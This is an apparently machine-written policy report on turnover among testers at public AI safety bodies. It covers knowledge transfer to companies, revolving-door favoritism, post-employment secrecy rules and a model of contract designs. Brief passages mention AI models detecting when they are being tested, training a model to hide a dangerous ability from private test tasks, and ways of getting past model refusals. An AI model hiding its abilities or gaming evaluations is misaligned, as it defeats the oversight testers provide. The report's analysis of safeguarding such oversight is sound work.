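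By this account, a company that had never tested its models for dangerous abilities could learn a lot from a former tester. Frontier companies would learn less because they already have testing teams. A former tester would also find it easier to introduce a new test in a side project than to change how a company trains its models or decides whether to release them. Training and release are central to the company's business, and careful practice matters most there.

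Rosenkopf and Almeida (2003), in *Overcoming Local Search Through Alliances and Mobility*, examined 74 chip companies founded in the 1980s. They paired each one with every other company in a sample of 190 and found 121 moves by inventors within the 13,986 pairs. Allowing for factors such as location, size and number of patents, each move was associated with about 43% more citations of the inventor's old employer in the early 1990s.

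The effect was stronger when the two companies worked on different technologies. When their technologies were very similar, a move was associated with fewer citations, if anything. Inventors were more than five times as likely to move between similar companies, so most of them moved to companies where their knowledge added least. Rosenkopf and Almeida suggest that people who join a close competitor avoid patenting anything that might lead to a lawsuit over confidentiality. A former tester may be equally careful not to use what she learned at the public body.

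Singh and Agrawal argue in *Recruiting for Ideas* (2010) that such comparisons exaggerate the effect of hiring, because firms recruit people whose work already interests them. They found that firms cited their future recruits' patents unusually often even before hiring them. They therefore measured how citation rates changed after the move for 3,976 patents by inventors who changed firms, and compared this with the change for similar patents by inventors who stayed.

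Hiring an inventor was associated with a 202% increase in the firm's use of her earlier ideas, but from a very low base. The rate rose from 0.014 to about 0.04 citations per patent per year, or one extra citation a year for every 39 patents. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit building on her own work, and only a third came from inventors who had not collaborated with her. The recruit's own share also stayed high for years, although it should have fallen if her colleagues had gradually learned what she knew.

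If safety practices spread in the same way, a company that hires a former tester gains one careful employee and perhaps a few more careful colleagues, and it could lose much of the benefit when she resigns. *Learning by hiring*, a different paper from Song and colleagues' similarly titled one, is a little more encouraging. In 94 American chemical engineering departments, newcomers improved the research of recently arrived colleagues more than that of long-serving ones, and departments whose members often worked together gained more. Frontier companies have many recent recruits, who may still be open to changing how they work.

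But staff sometimes resist a newcomer's methods. *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*, from the Spanish business school Esade, describes research by Pham and co-authors on firms whose ways of working reinforce one another. Employees in such firms may be reluctant to change, even when the newcomer was hired to bring something new. A company with a fast and profitable routine for releasing models could easily be one of these firms.

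All these studies measure research ideas or output, which employers want. Holding back a product until tests are complete costs the employer money, so safety habits probably spread less easily than patented inventions.

### Influence inside AI companies

There appears to be no study of what former staff of public AI safety bodies do inside companies. Two of the best-known leavers went to Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI safety institute, leads its work on beneficial uses of AI in areas such as health and education. Matt Clifford, who drafted the British government's AI action plan, has taken a senior role there, according to AInauten's *Architect of British government's AI strategy joins Anthropic*. Both may well influence the company, but neither was a tester, so their moves don't show whether testers keep their habits.

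Irving moved the other way, from a company to the UK institute. He still thought technical safety work was critically important, but he joined because he also thought coordination was important and short of resources. He seems to have judged that one more person would add more in government than in a company. If he was right, the companies already had capable safety researchers, and many of the former testers they hire are taking jobs that someone nearly as good would otherwise have filled.

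A former tester has knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, because she has seen how several companies' models behave in the same tests. But confidentiality rules may forbid her to use it.

Some people with much more authority have left companies after disagreements over safety. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured when it made the promise. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic.

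Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, interprets his resignation as a sign that defense demands and competition between countries are starting to override safeguards inside companies. One resignation is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

Neither man had come from a public body, so their cases are evidence about the pressures on safety staff in general. If the head of a safety team can lose an argument about resources, a former tester several levels below him can't count on winning one. However, public resignations give a biased picture, because a tester who persuades her manager to delay a release by a week leaves no public record. Influence is probably more common than it appears from the known cases.

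Former staff may also be useful to the body they left. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that when chip firms lost employees to other firms, they became more likely to cite those firms' patents, so knowledge flowed in both directions. A public AI safety body with former colleagues at a company might hear sooner about a new training method or get questions answered faster. These ties could also make it harder for the body's staff to criticize the company.

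### Routes that need nobody to leave

Companies can also adopt a public body's methods without hiring anyone from it. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as open source, so anyone can use and change it. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a scorer that judges the answers. A company that runs one of the institute's published tests uses the same tasks and scoring as the institute, and can keep using them after the employee who introduced them has left.

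Companies can get testing methods from Inspect, but it is less useful for passing on a former tester's habits and can't replace her judgment. A company could run every test the day before a release and ignore the results. A former tester would be more likely to question a reassuring score and argue for more time to look into it.

Software and published methods also reach companies that are unlikely to hire former staff. AISI found that two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both can be downloaded by anyone, and both come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to recruit many former British officials. But those companies can use Inspect as easily as a company in London can.

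Joint tests can change a product quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is more direct evidence of a public body's influence than any known case of a former tester changing a company's practices, although companies have more reason to publicize flaws they fixed than those they did not.

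The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can also influence research through partnerships and grants. It recently expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement, and it tells candidates for its model transparency team that they may work with outside research teams. According to AISI, its Alignment Project had funded 60 projects by February 2026, with total funding of £27 million. That is an average of £450,000 each if all the money goes to those projects. The grants pay people to work on safety without having to join the government or a company.

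Secondments fall between these methods and a permanent move. If the institute lent a tester to a company's safety team for six months, she would have a job to return to and so less need to please the company. But Singh and Agrawal's results suggest that the company could lose almost half of the benefit when she went back, unless she spent the time training its staff.

Borrowing an engineer from a company might work better, because she would take the institute's methods back to her job and to colleagues who already knew her. To avoid a conflict of interest, the institute could have her work on Inspect or on models that anyone can download.

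Former testers could plausibly make companies more careful, but this is a poor reason for a public AI safety body to adopt a term cap. The body can publish its software, run joint tests and arrange secondments while keeping its testers, and the evidence for joint tests is better than the evidence that former staff influence companies. The possible influence of former testers is still a reasonable argument for staying on good terms with those who leave anyway.

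### How to test the claim

Researchers could adapt Weng and colleagues' method to test whether habits last. When leaving the public body, each tester would read the records of a model's tests, decide what they showed, and recommend whether to release the model. Examiners who didn't know her employer would grade the work, and she would do a similar exercise one year and three years later.

The hardest part of testing whether former staff carry safety practices into companies is finding the right people to compare them with, since anyone who chooses to work for a public AI safety body probably cares about safety already. One solution is to compare them with applicants whom the body nearly hired. The UK institute has six selection stages, so it knows who was rejected at the last one, and many of those applicants will have gone to companies instead. If former testers follow safety practices more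 closely than these applicants do, training at the institute would be a likely reason.

A second part of the study would look for changes in the companies. The researchers would list specific practices, such as continuing to test a model after its first refusal, testing it without its safeguards, and reporting failed runs. They would record how often a team followed these practices before and after it hired a former tester, and do the same for similar teams that had hired someone else. Like Singh and Agrawal, they would count the recruit's own work separately from her colleagues'. They would also record whether any team had delayed a release because of a test result, to show whether the practices survived commercial pressure.

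Secondments would be easier to study than permanent moves, because both employers know the dates in advance and the person comes back. *Learning by Seconding* studied the US National Science Foundation's rotators, academics on temporary assignment there.

The main obstacle is the small number of leavers. The exercise would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, the size that Weng and colleagues found, and about 63 in each group for a difference of 0.5. If the UK institute lost 12 testers a year and all of them took part, reaching 63 would take more than five years, so several governments would have to pool their leavers. The study of company teams would also need access to internal records, which governments could ask for in the agreements under which they test companies' models.

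## Rules for leavers who have seen unreleased AI models

A company that hires a former tester gets her careful habits, but also whatever she remembers about its competitors. She may also have gone easy on the company's models before she left because she hoped to work there. Governments have rules against both problems, but they wrote most of them for officials who award contracts or regulate companies.

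### What a tester remembers

The time limits in this table are rough estimates.

| What she knows | Who could misuse it | How long it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do and when it will launch | Competitors and investors | Until the launch, often a few months |
| A weakness that the company hasn't fixed | Criminals and hostile governments | Until someone fixes it |
| A company's trade secrets, such as how it trains models | Competitors | Perhaps a year or two |
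| How the tests work, including private tasks and scoring | Any company whose models the body tests | As long as the body uses those tests |

A company can fix some weaknesses within a day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. Others last much longer, because a method of getting past one model's refusals may work on several companies' models, and there may be no known way to stop it.

Trade secrets are the hardest to identify. Even if companies don't tell testers how they train their models, a tester who has read thousands of a model's answers can guess some of it. She may also know that a company spent months on a method that didn't work. She could steer colleagues at her next employer away from that method without showing them a document, and it would be hard to prove that she had used a secret.

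A company that knew the private test tasks could train its next model to do well on them or to hide a dangerous ability, which would make that model's results worthless.

Much of what a leaver knows isn't secret. English courts let former employees use their general skill and knowledge, but not their old employer's trade secrets. For example, it is general knowledge that models can often detect when they are being tested, but the fact that one company's next model does so far more often than its last one is probably a trade secret.

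### Favoring a future employer

A confidentiality agreement covers what a tester discloses after she leaves, and the company whose information she reveals will complain if it finds out. The agreement does nothing about favoritism, which happens while she is still in her post and gives the company that benefits no reason to complain.

Some of the best evidence of favoritism comes from the US patent office, whose examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors hire law firms to handle their applications, and these firms like to recruit former examiners at much higher pay. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked decisions on more than a million applications to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners had granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

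The examiners who left were also more generous, by 6.2–11%, to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. They favored firms near their old university too, which examiners who stayed at the office did not. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. These patterns make it less likely that examiners favored their future employers simply because they thought alike. Patents granted to a future employer received 21–27% fewer citations, so they were also worse if citations are a fair measure. Examiners get their applications more or less at random, so they can't just have picked the easy ones.

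Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tracked 336 trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later left for private law firms. The study measured how tough each lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

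On average, the lawyers who left for law firms had been at least as tough as the rest. Those who joined firms that often defend companies against the SEC had been tougher. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for how often it did this work, rather than the median firm, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher chance of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher chance of a charge against the chief executive in the lawyer's earlier cases. Defense firms want people who know how to win such cases, so a tough record may be the best way to get hired by one.

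However, some outcomes were weaker when lawyers bound for these firms worked near senior officials in Washington or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues did not find the same weakness in lawyers' last year at the agency. This is mildly reassuring about term caps, which give everyone a last year.

The study covers only cases that the SEC had already filed, and the agency doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study casts doubt revolving door hurts SEC*. He had found contacts between current and former staff long before any litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on the SEC inconclusive.

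The two studies' findings may differ because toughness harms different parties in each case. When an SEC lawyer wins large damages, the accused company pays them and its law firm still collects its fee. When a patent examiner refuses an application, the applicant's law firm is left with a disappointed client. A tester's position is closer to the examiner's, because a bad result can delay the product of a company that might hire her. She also makes many small decisions that few people check, such as when to stop trying to get past a model's refusal. Tabakovic and Wollmann likewise describe supervisors' approval of patent decisions as mostly a rubber stamp.

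A company's own testing team might want to hire a public tester who found faults it had missed. Tough testing could therefore help a tester get hired if safety staff make the decision, but probably not if product managers can veto it. Nobody appears to have studied this for AI testers. Until someone does, a public body would be wise to guard against leavers favoring possible employers by having a second tester, who isn't looking for a job, reread a sample of every leaver's recent work.

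### The rules and who enforces them

| Rule | Whom it binds | How long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Current and former officials and government contractors | No time limit | Prosecutors, usually with the Attorney General's consent |
| Confidentiality clause | Whoever signed it | Often until the information is public | The employer, in a civil court |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Civil servants | 1 year, or 2 for senior grades | The department they left, in most cases |
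| Article 16, EU Staff Regulations | EU officials and, with adaptations, temporary and contract staff | 2 years | The institution they left |
| US post-employment statute | Former federal employees | 1 year, 2 years or for life, depending on the ban | The Department of Justice |
| Non-compete clause | Whoever signed it, where the clause is valid | Often up to a year | The employer, in a civil court |
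| OPCW secrecy agreement | OPCW staff | Employment plus 5 years | The director-general |
| IAEA duty of discretion | IAEA staff | No time limit | The director general |

The Official Secrets Act would cover only part of what a tester knows. Staff of the intelligence services, and others whom a minister has formally notified, commit a crime if they disclose anything they learned in that work. Ordinary officials commit a crime only if the disclosure is damaging and concerns a protected subject, such as defense or international relations. Information that would help someone commit a crime is also protected, which might include an unfixed way to make a model write malware but wouldn't include a company's launch date. Passing trade secrets to a foreign power is a separate and more serious crime under the National Security Act 2023.

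A confidentiality clause covers much more, including launch dates and private test tasks. The employer can ask a court to stop a disclosure or award damages, but the employer has to find out about the disclosure first, and damages from a 32-year-old researcher wouldn't cover the loss of a secret worth millions.

### The British rules on new jobs

The UK institute's employees are civil servants, so the Business Appointment Rules apply to them on fixed-term as well as permanent contracts. The government's guidance, *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, gives favoritism and the misuse of sensitive information as reasons for the rules. Below the senior grades, leavers need permission for a new job only in certain circumstances, such as having had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service or access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors.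 Nearly every tester who joined a frontier company would probably meet both conditions.

The department can approve the job outright or attach conditions. It can make her wait, forbid her to lobby the government for the company, or keep her out of part of the company's business. It must tell the company about any conditions. The guidance doesn't list outsiders on secondment to the civil service among the people it covers. The institute takes such people and would be wise to write the same terms into their agreements.

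Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on the most senior leavers. Its former chair Eric Pickles told members of Parliament that it was "next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The government closed it and gave its work on officials to the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment. The commission's head wrote in *Advising on exits* (Stuart, 2025) that it would advise only on the most senior officials and that departments would still handle the vast majority of cases. The commission planned to start auditing how departments handled them in 2026.

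An ordinary tester would therefore apply to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which employs her. Departments publish summaries of their decisions on senior staff but not on testers like her, so a rival company couldn't check whether anyone had protected its secrets.

The guidance sets no penalty for a leaver who ignores the conditions. In March 2026, after a scandal over Peter Mandelson's appointment as an ambassador, the government ordered a review of whether the rules were "fit for purpose", according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime*. In July the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, advised the Cabinet Office to explore sanctions, as Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reports. In November, the Institute for Government's *Modernising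 post-government employment rules is long overdue* still called for reform.

### Brussels and Washington

Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, staff who leave the EU's AI Office must tell the Commission about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or set conditions. It has 30 working days to decide, and if it does not reply in that time, the person may take the job. Article 17 also forbids former staff from disclosing unpublished information they received at work, with no time limit.

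The Commission can forbid a job outright, while a British department can only delay an ordinary tester's new job, usually by up to a year. A ban is harder to enforce once the official has left. The Commission can withhold part of a former official's pension as discipline, but that is no threat to someone who won't draw one for 30 years.

American law mostly restricts what former officials do for a new employer, not where they work. The main statute, section 207 of the federal criminal code, permanently bars them from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or investigation, in which they took a substantial part. For two years, the ban also covers specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year in government. Senior officials also may not contact their old agency on behalf of others for one year.

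The case of Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC who joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, shows the limits of this approach. For a year he couldn't appear before the SEC for the firm's clients, but he could still give "behind-the-scenes" advice, according to POGO's *Former SEC enforcer joins major law firm*. A former CAISI tester who never spoke to the government again could advise her new company freely under section 207, though other laws protect trade secrets and classified information.

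American law is stricter about favoritism. Section 208 makes it a crime for a federal employee to work on a matter that affects the finances of a company with which she is negotiating a job. A tester at CAISI would have to stop testing a company's models as soon as job talks with it began.

### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete clause bars a person from working for a competitor for some time after she leaves. The US Federal Trade Commission banned most of them in 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked the ban before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. State law therefore still mainly governs them. California, where several frontier companies are based, treats nearly all non-competes as unenforceable, even those signed elsewhere. British courts enforce one only if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. In late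 2025 the British government asked for views on limiting or banning non-competes.

A public AI safety body doesn't compete with AI companies, so it would have to persuade a court that protecting those companies' secrets, and its own access to their models, was a legitimate interest. A court might plausibly accept this, but a body shouldn't rely on that argument to keep its access.

Paid leave is more reliable. A bank often keeps a departing trader on its payroll for a few months without giving her work, and because she is still an employee, she can't start elsewhere. The British rules allow something similar but don't guarantee it. During a waiting period, the department should first try to find the leaver other work, and only then may it consider paying her, after consulting the Cabinet Office.

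A fixed-term contract makes it easier to end a tester's access before she leaves, because everyone knows the end date. The body could stop showing her unreleased models six months before then and have her train her successor, write up her methods or test models that anyone can download. Most of what she knew about unreleased models would be public by the time she left. Like any overlap with a successor, these six months would take up a much larger share of a short term than of a long one, and the arrangement would not cover people who resign early.

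### Former chemical and nuclear inspectors

Inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA see inside plants whose owners compete with each other, and governments accepted inspections only with promises of secrecy. Under the chemical weapons treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, every OPCW staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts five years after she leaves. Inspectors may request only the information they need, and may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to the treaty.

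The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their duties. Under its staff regulations, the duty of discretion continues after they leave, with no time limit.

Neither duty by itself stops a former inspector from working for a company whose plant she inspected. That may be reasonable for inspectors, who mostly check whether a plant matches its owner's declaration. But testers usually learn more about a product's faults and potential, and their knowledge is worth more to a competitor. Five years, though, would outlast nearly any secret about a particular AI model.

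The rule about what inspectors may request is useful to copy, because a tester can't disclose what she never saw. A body could also assign each tester to one company, so that she had no competitor's secrets to take with her. But she would then know only that company's staff and would be more likely to favor it. She also couldn't compare models across companies, which is much of what makes her judgment valuable.

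### A laboratory outside national law

An international AI safety laboratory would write its own staff rules, as CERN does. For three years after leaving, CERN personnel may not express personal opinions about its functioning or activities without written permission from the director-general. They may never do anything "morally or materially prejudicial" to CERN, and they always need permission to answer a court's request for information about it.

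Such rules are hard to enforce. The laboratory can't dismiss someone who has already left. Nor can it bring a case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears complaints by staff against organizations and not the reverse. It could go to a national court, but it might have to give up some of its own immunity. The former employee may also have immunity for her official acts, although at CERN the director-general can waive it. The court would also need a law to apply, and a breach of internal staff rules isn't automatically an offense anywhere.

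The OPCW's founders ran into this problem in the 1990s. One of their working groups was supposed to discuss how national courts could deal with people who breached confidentiality, and who would compensate the victims. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission, nobody had made further proposals on either question. The treaty lets the director-general waive a staff member's immunity after a serious breach, but this helps only if some country has a law that allows it to prosecute the staff member.

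The treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, offers a better solution. Article 194 requires staff to keep Euratom's secrets even after they leave. Each member state must treat a leak as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and must prosecute people within its jurisdiction if the Commission or another affected member state asks. An AI laboratory's treaty could include the same clause, but it would bind only member states, so it would not cover someone who moved to San Francisco unless the United States had joined.

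Payments and contracts could partly make up for restrictions that courts cannot enforce against leavers. The laboratory could withhold some of the end-of-contract payment until the restrictions expire, or pay leavers monthly during a waiting period and stop if they broke the terms. It could also require each company that takes part in testing to agree to keep former testers off certain work. A company that broke this agreement would risk its relationship with the laboratory.

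### One job offer

Suppose a tester at the UK institute earns £100,000 and is below the senior grades. In the past two years she has tested unreleased models from companies A, B and C. Company B offers her £400,000 to join its safety testing team. A will launch its next model in two months and C in five. She also knows how to bypass the safeguards on A's and C's current models, and neither company has fixed the weakness.

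1. She tells her manager about the talks. The British rules require her to get approval before accepting the job, but they set no clear moment for disclosing a first conversation. The institute should take her off B's models at once, and off A's and C's as well, because a harsh report on a competitor would also help B.
2. She applies to her department. She has dealt with B and has seen its competitors' secrets, so she needs permission and shouldn't accept or announce the job until she has it.
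3. The department decides how long she must wait. Six months would take her past both launches, and the most it could normally require is a year from her last day. It could also forbid her to deal with the institute on B's behalf, or to work on any test of how B's models compare with A's and C's.
4. Someone has to bear the cost of the wait. If the department can't find her other work and agrees to pay her salary, six months costs it £50,000. She loses £150,000 compared with starting at B immediately.
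5. She starts at B. Her confidentiality duties still cover the unfixed weakness and the institute's private tasks. If B's model has the same weakness, she will be tempted to fix it, and she may be able to do so without telling anyone that A's and C's models have it too. She should ask the institute first.
6. A year after she left, the rules on her new job expire. Only her confidentiality duties and the criminal law remain.

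The European Commission could have forbidden her move to B for two years. At CAISI, she could probably have started at B the following Monday, if she had stopped work on B's models when the job talks began. At an international laboratory with CERN's rules, the outcome would depend on whether the director-general considered the job incompatible with her former functions, and on whether a ban could be enforced.

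The fifth step is the most vulnerable part of the British procedure, because nobody outside B can see what she does there, and A and C have to trust her. They already face this risk when researchers move between frontier companies with far more detailed knowledge of how to train a model. A can't prevent its engineers from leaving, but it can stop giving the institute early access. The institute therefore has to worry about what A believes as much as about what its former tester does. Publishing its rules and the number of people it has made to wait would probably help.

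### What strict rules cost

Applicants will take these rules into account. A one-year wait before joining an AI company adds half to the length of a two-year contract but only a ninth to a nine-year one, so strict restrictions suit short contracts poorly. They are also hard to defend when the laboratory chose the leaving date. A laboratory that makes a tester leave and then bars her from the few companies that want her skills should at least pay her while she waits.

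The UK institute could afford to put departing testers on paid leave. If 12 left each year and half of them needed six months' pay at £100,000 a year, it would cost £300,000, less than 0.5% of the institute's funding. Paid leave would still put off some of the people with the best offers, because it wouldn't make up for a lost company salary.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found favoritism among patent examiners, but they warn that their results alone don't justify restrictions. Bans could keep talented people out of the patent office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. Both points apply to AI testers. A long ban would also defeat one purpose of turnover, which is to bring careful habits into companies. A tester barred from joining a company for two years can't do that in the meantime, and her knowledge of current models will be out of date when she arrives. The ban would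 also push more leavers toward universities and nonprofits, which a supporter of independent research might like.

The most serious drawback of secrecy is that it can stop people from giving warnings. A former tester might learn that a company has released a model without fixing a weakness she reported. British whistleblowing law protects workers who report dangers, even after they have left, unless making the report is a crime. Someone charged under the Official Secrets Act can't argue that the disclosure served the public interest. Under a rule like CERN's on personal opinions, she would need her old director's permission to criticize how the laboratory handled the matter.

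Exemptions for whistleblowers are hard to design, because people disagree about who counts as one. In 2019 a leaked OPCW engineering assessment cast doubt on the OPCW's account of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An investigation for the OPCW found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. The director-general said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views. Their supporters thought the OPCW had suppressed dissent. The OPCW was judging a complaint about itself, so neither side had much reason to trust the other's account.

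An AI safety body could avoid some of this by naming an outside recipient in advance, such as a parliamentary committee whose members have security clearance or a regulator that doesn't run the tests. Former staff could tell that recipient anything, at any time, without asking permission. They would still have to keep the details of an unfixed weakness from the public, because publishing them would help attackers before the company could fix it. But they should be free to say publicly that they had made a report and that nobody had responded.

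## Three contract designs compared in a laboratory of 200 people

How many people leave a laboratory each year depends partly on their contracts and partly on how often they resign. A simple model can separate the two. The example here is an illustration, not a forecast. A public AI safety laboratory with 200 staff, a little smaller than the UK institute was in 2025, chooses between three designs:

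1. **Cap.** Everyone must leave after nine years, as nearly all staff must at EMBL.
2. **Mix.** Everyone starts on a five-year contract. The laboratory then gives permanent posts to 30% of those still there, and the rest leave. This is a simplified version of CERN's system.
3. **Permanent.** Everyone has an indefinite contract from the start.

Suppose that staff quit at the same constant rate *h* per year under all three designs. The laboratory replaces each leaver at once, never dismisses anyone, and has existed long enough for the makeup of its staff to settle.

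### The average stay

The share of recruits who haven't quit after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*), where *e* is about 2.718. At *h* = 0.05, 4.9% quit in their first year, and at *h* = 0.2, 18% do. Adding up this share over the whole length of a contract gives the average stay:

- Under the cap, it is (1 − *e*^(−9*h*))/*h*.
- Under the mix, the first five years contribute (1 − *e*^(−5*h*))/*h*. A share *e*^(−5*h*) of recruits reach the decision, 30% of them win a permanent post, and those people stay another 1/*h* years on average. This adds 0.3·*e*^(−5*h*)/*h*.
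- With permanent posts for all, it is 1/*h*.

At *h* = 0.05, the average stay under the cap is (1 − *e*^(−0.45))/0.05 = (1 − 0.638)/0.05 = 7.2 years. The average for the mix is 9.1 years. The first five years contribute (1 − *e*^(−0.25))/0.05 = (1 − 0.779)/0.05 = 4.4 years, and the permanent posts contribute 0.3 × 0.779/0.05 = 4.7 years. With permanent posts for all, the average is 1/0.05 = 20 years.

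The number of recruits each year multiplied by their average stay must equal 200, so the number of people who leave each year is 200 divided by the average stay. The share of staff with more than nine years' service is the part of the average stay that falls after year nine, divided by the whole average. Under the mix, that part is 0.3 × 0.638/0.05 = 3.8 years out of 9.1, or 42%. With permanent posts for all, the share is *e*^(−9*h*), or 64%.

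| Quit rate and design | Average stay | Resign each year | Contract ends each year | Over nine years' service | Half of today's staff gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.05, cap | 7.2 years | 10 | 18 | 0% | 4.0 years |
| *h* = 0.05, mix | 9.1 years | 10 | 12 | 42% | 5.5 years |
| *h* = 0.05, permanent | 20 years | 10 | 0 | 64% | 13.9 years |
| *h* = 0.2, cap | 4.2 years | 40 | 8 | 0% | 2.7 years |
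| *h* = 0.2, mix | 3.7 years | 40 | 14 | 7% | 2.3 years |
| *h* = 0.2, permanent | 5 years | 40 | 0 | 17% | 3.5 years |

The last column roughly measures how quickly a director could change the laboratory's direction without dismissing anyone. At the low quit rate, a cap lets her move half the posts to new work in four years instead of fourteen. At the high rate, it shortens the time by less than a year.

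### When the contract matters

The nine-year cap shortens the average stay, compared with permanent posts, by the fraction *e*^(−9*h*), which is also the share of recruits who would otherwise have stayed more than nine years. The reduction is 64% at a quit rate of *h* = 0.05 but only 17% at *h* = 0.2, so the effect of a cap depends largely on the quit rate.

The mix keeps people longer on average than the cap only if the quit rate is below about 9% a year. Above that, few people stay long enough to reach the nine-year limit, while the mix still ends the contracts of 70% of those who reach year five. To match the cap's average stay at *h* = 0.2, the laboratory would have to convert 55% of the people who reach year five.

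Under the mix, the same conversion rate gives the laboratory about 103 permanent staff out of 200 at the low quit rate, but only 30 at the high rate. To have 60 at the high rate, the director would have to convert 74% of those who reached year five. CERN caps the number of permanent posts, but a new laboratory with many resignations may need a minimum instead.

Two of the model's assumptions matter mostly at the low rate. The first is that permanent staff never retire. If they retired after 35 years, their average stay would be 16.5 years and 56% of staff would have more than nine years' service. The second is that people joined at different times. If the laboratory hired all 200 on the day it opened, about 128 of them would reach the nine-year cap together. Under the mix, about 109 would have to leave together after five years.

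### What is known about quit rates

No public AI safety body appears to publish a quit rate. AISI publishes the size of its technical staff but not the number who leave. A single year's figures would help a lot, because a body of 200 people would lose about 10 at the low rate and 40 at the high one, and chance would rarely make one rate look like the other.

Frontier companies don't appear to publish quit rates either, but SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate the share of recruits still at each company after two years. If people left at a constant rate, *h* is −ln(share)/2. The last three columns of the table show the model's results at that rate.

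| Company | Still there after two years | Implied *h* | Average stay, cap | Average stay, mix | Average stay, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.11 | 5.7 years | 5.4 years | 9.0 years |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 0.12 | 5.4 years | 5.0 years | 8.0 years |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.20 | 4.2 years | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 0.22 | 3.9 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |

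These rates probably overstate how often people quit, because a LinkedIn profile doesn't usually show whether someone resigned or lost their job, and Meta laid off thousands of people in late 2022 and 2023. The rates are also old. The people in the sample joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were too small and too young for anyone to assess their retention easily.

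Newer figures instead compare hires with departures. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

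This ratio depends on hiring as much as on resignations. A company that lost 10 people in a year would have a ratio of 12 if it hired 120 and 2 if it hired 20. The decline in DeepMind's ratio could therefore reflect slower hiring, though Nolan also describes falling morale and a series of senior departures.

The number of leavers equals the growth in staff divided by one less than the ratio, so a company's growth can be used to estimate a rough leaving rate. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022, or by 0.68 and 0.92 of average staff numbers over the year. If 2025 was a typical year, the leaving rate was about 0.68/4.7 = 0.14 at OpenAI and 0.92/21 = 0.04 at Anthropic. Both are lower than SignalFire's figures imply, and Anthropic's is much lower.

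Zeki also counted 29 named authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and found that 13 had left. That is a departure rate of about 0.12 a year since the paper came out in 2021, the same as SignalFire's figure for DeepMind. But 29 people is a small group, and rivals had unusual reason to recruit them.

Length of service is an even worse guide to how many people leave, because fast hiring also shortens it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the number of staff grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026. A company growing steadily at that pace doubles in about nine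 months, so half its staff would have joined in the last nine months even if nobody had left.

Well-known resignations don't help much either. Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the exits of two executives in August by arguing that people scrutinize every departure from the company. He had an obvious interest in playing them down, but he was right that a list of famous leavers doesn't show how often people leave.

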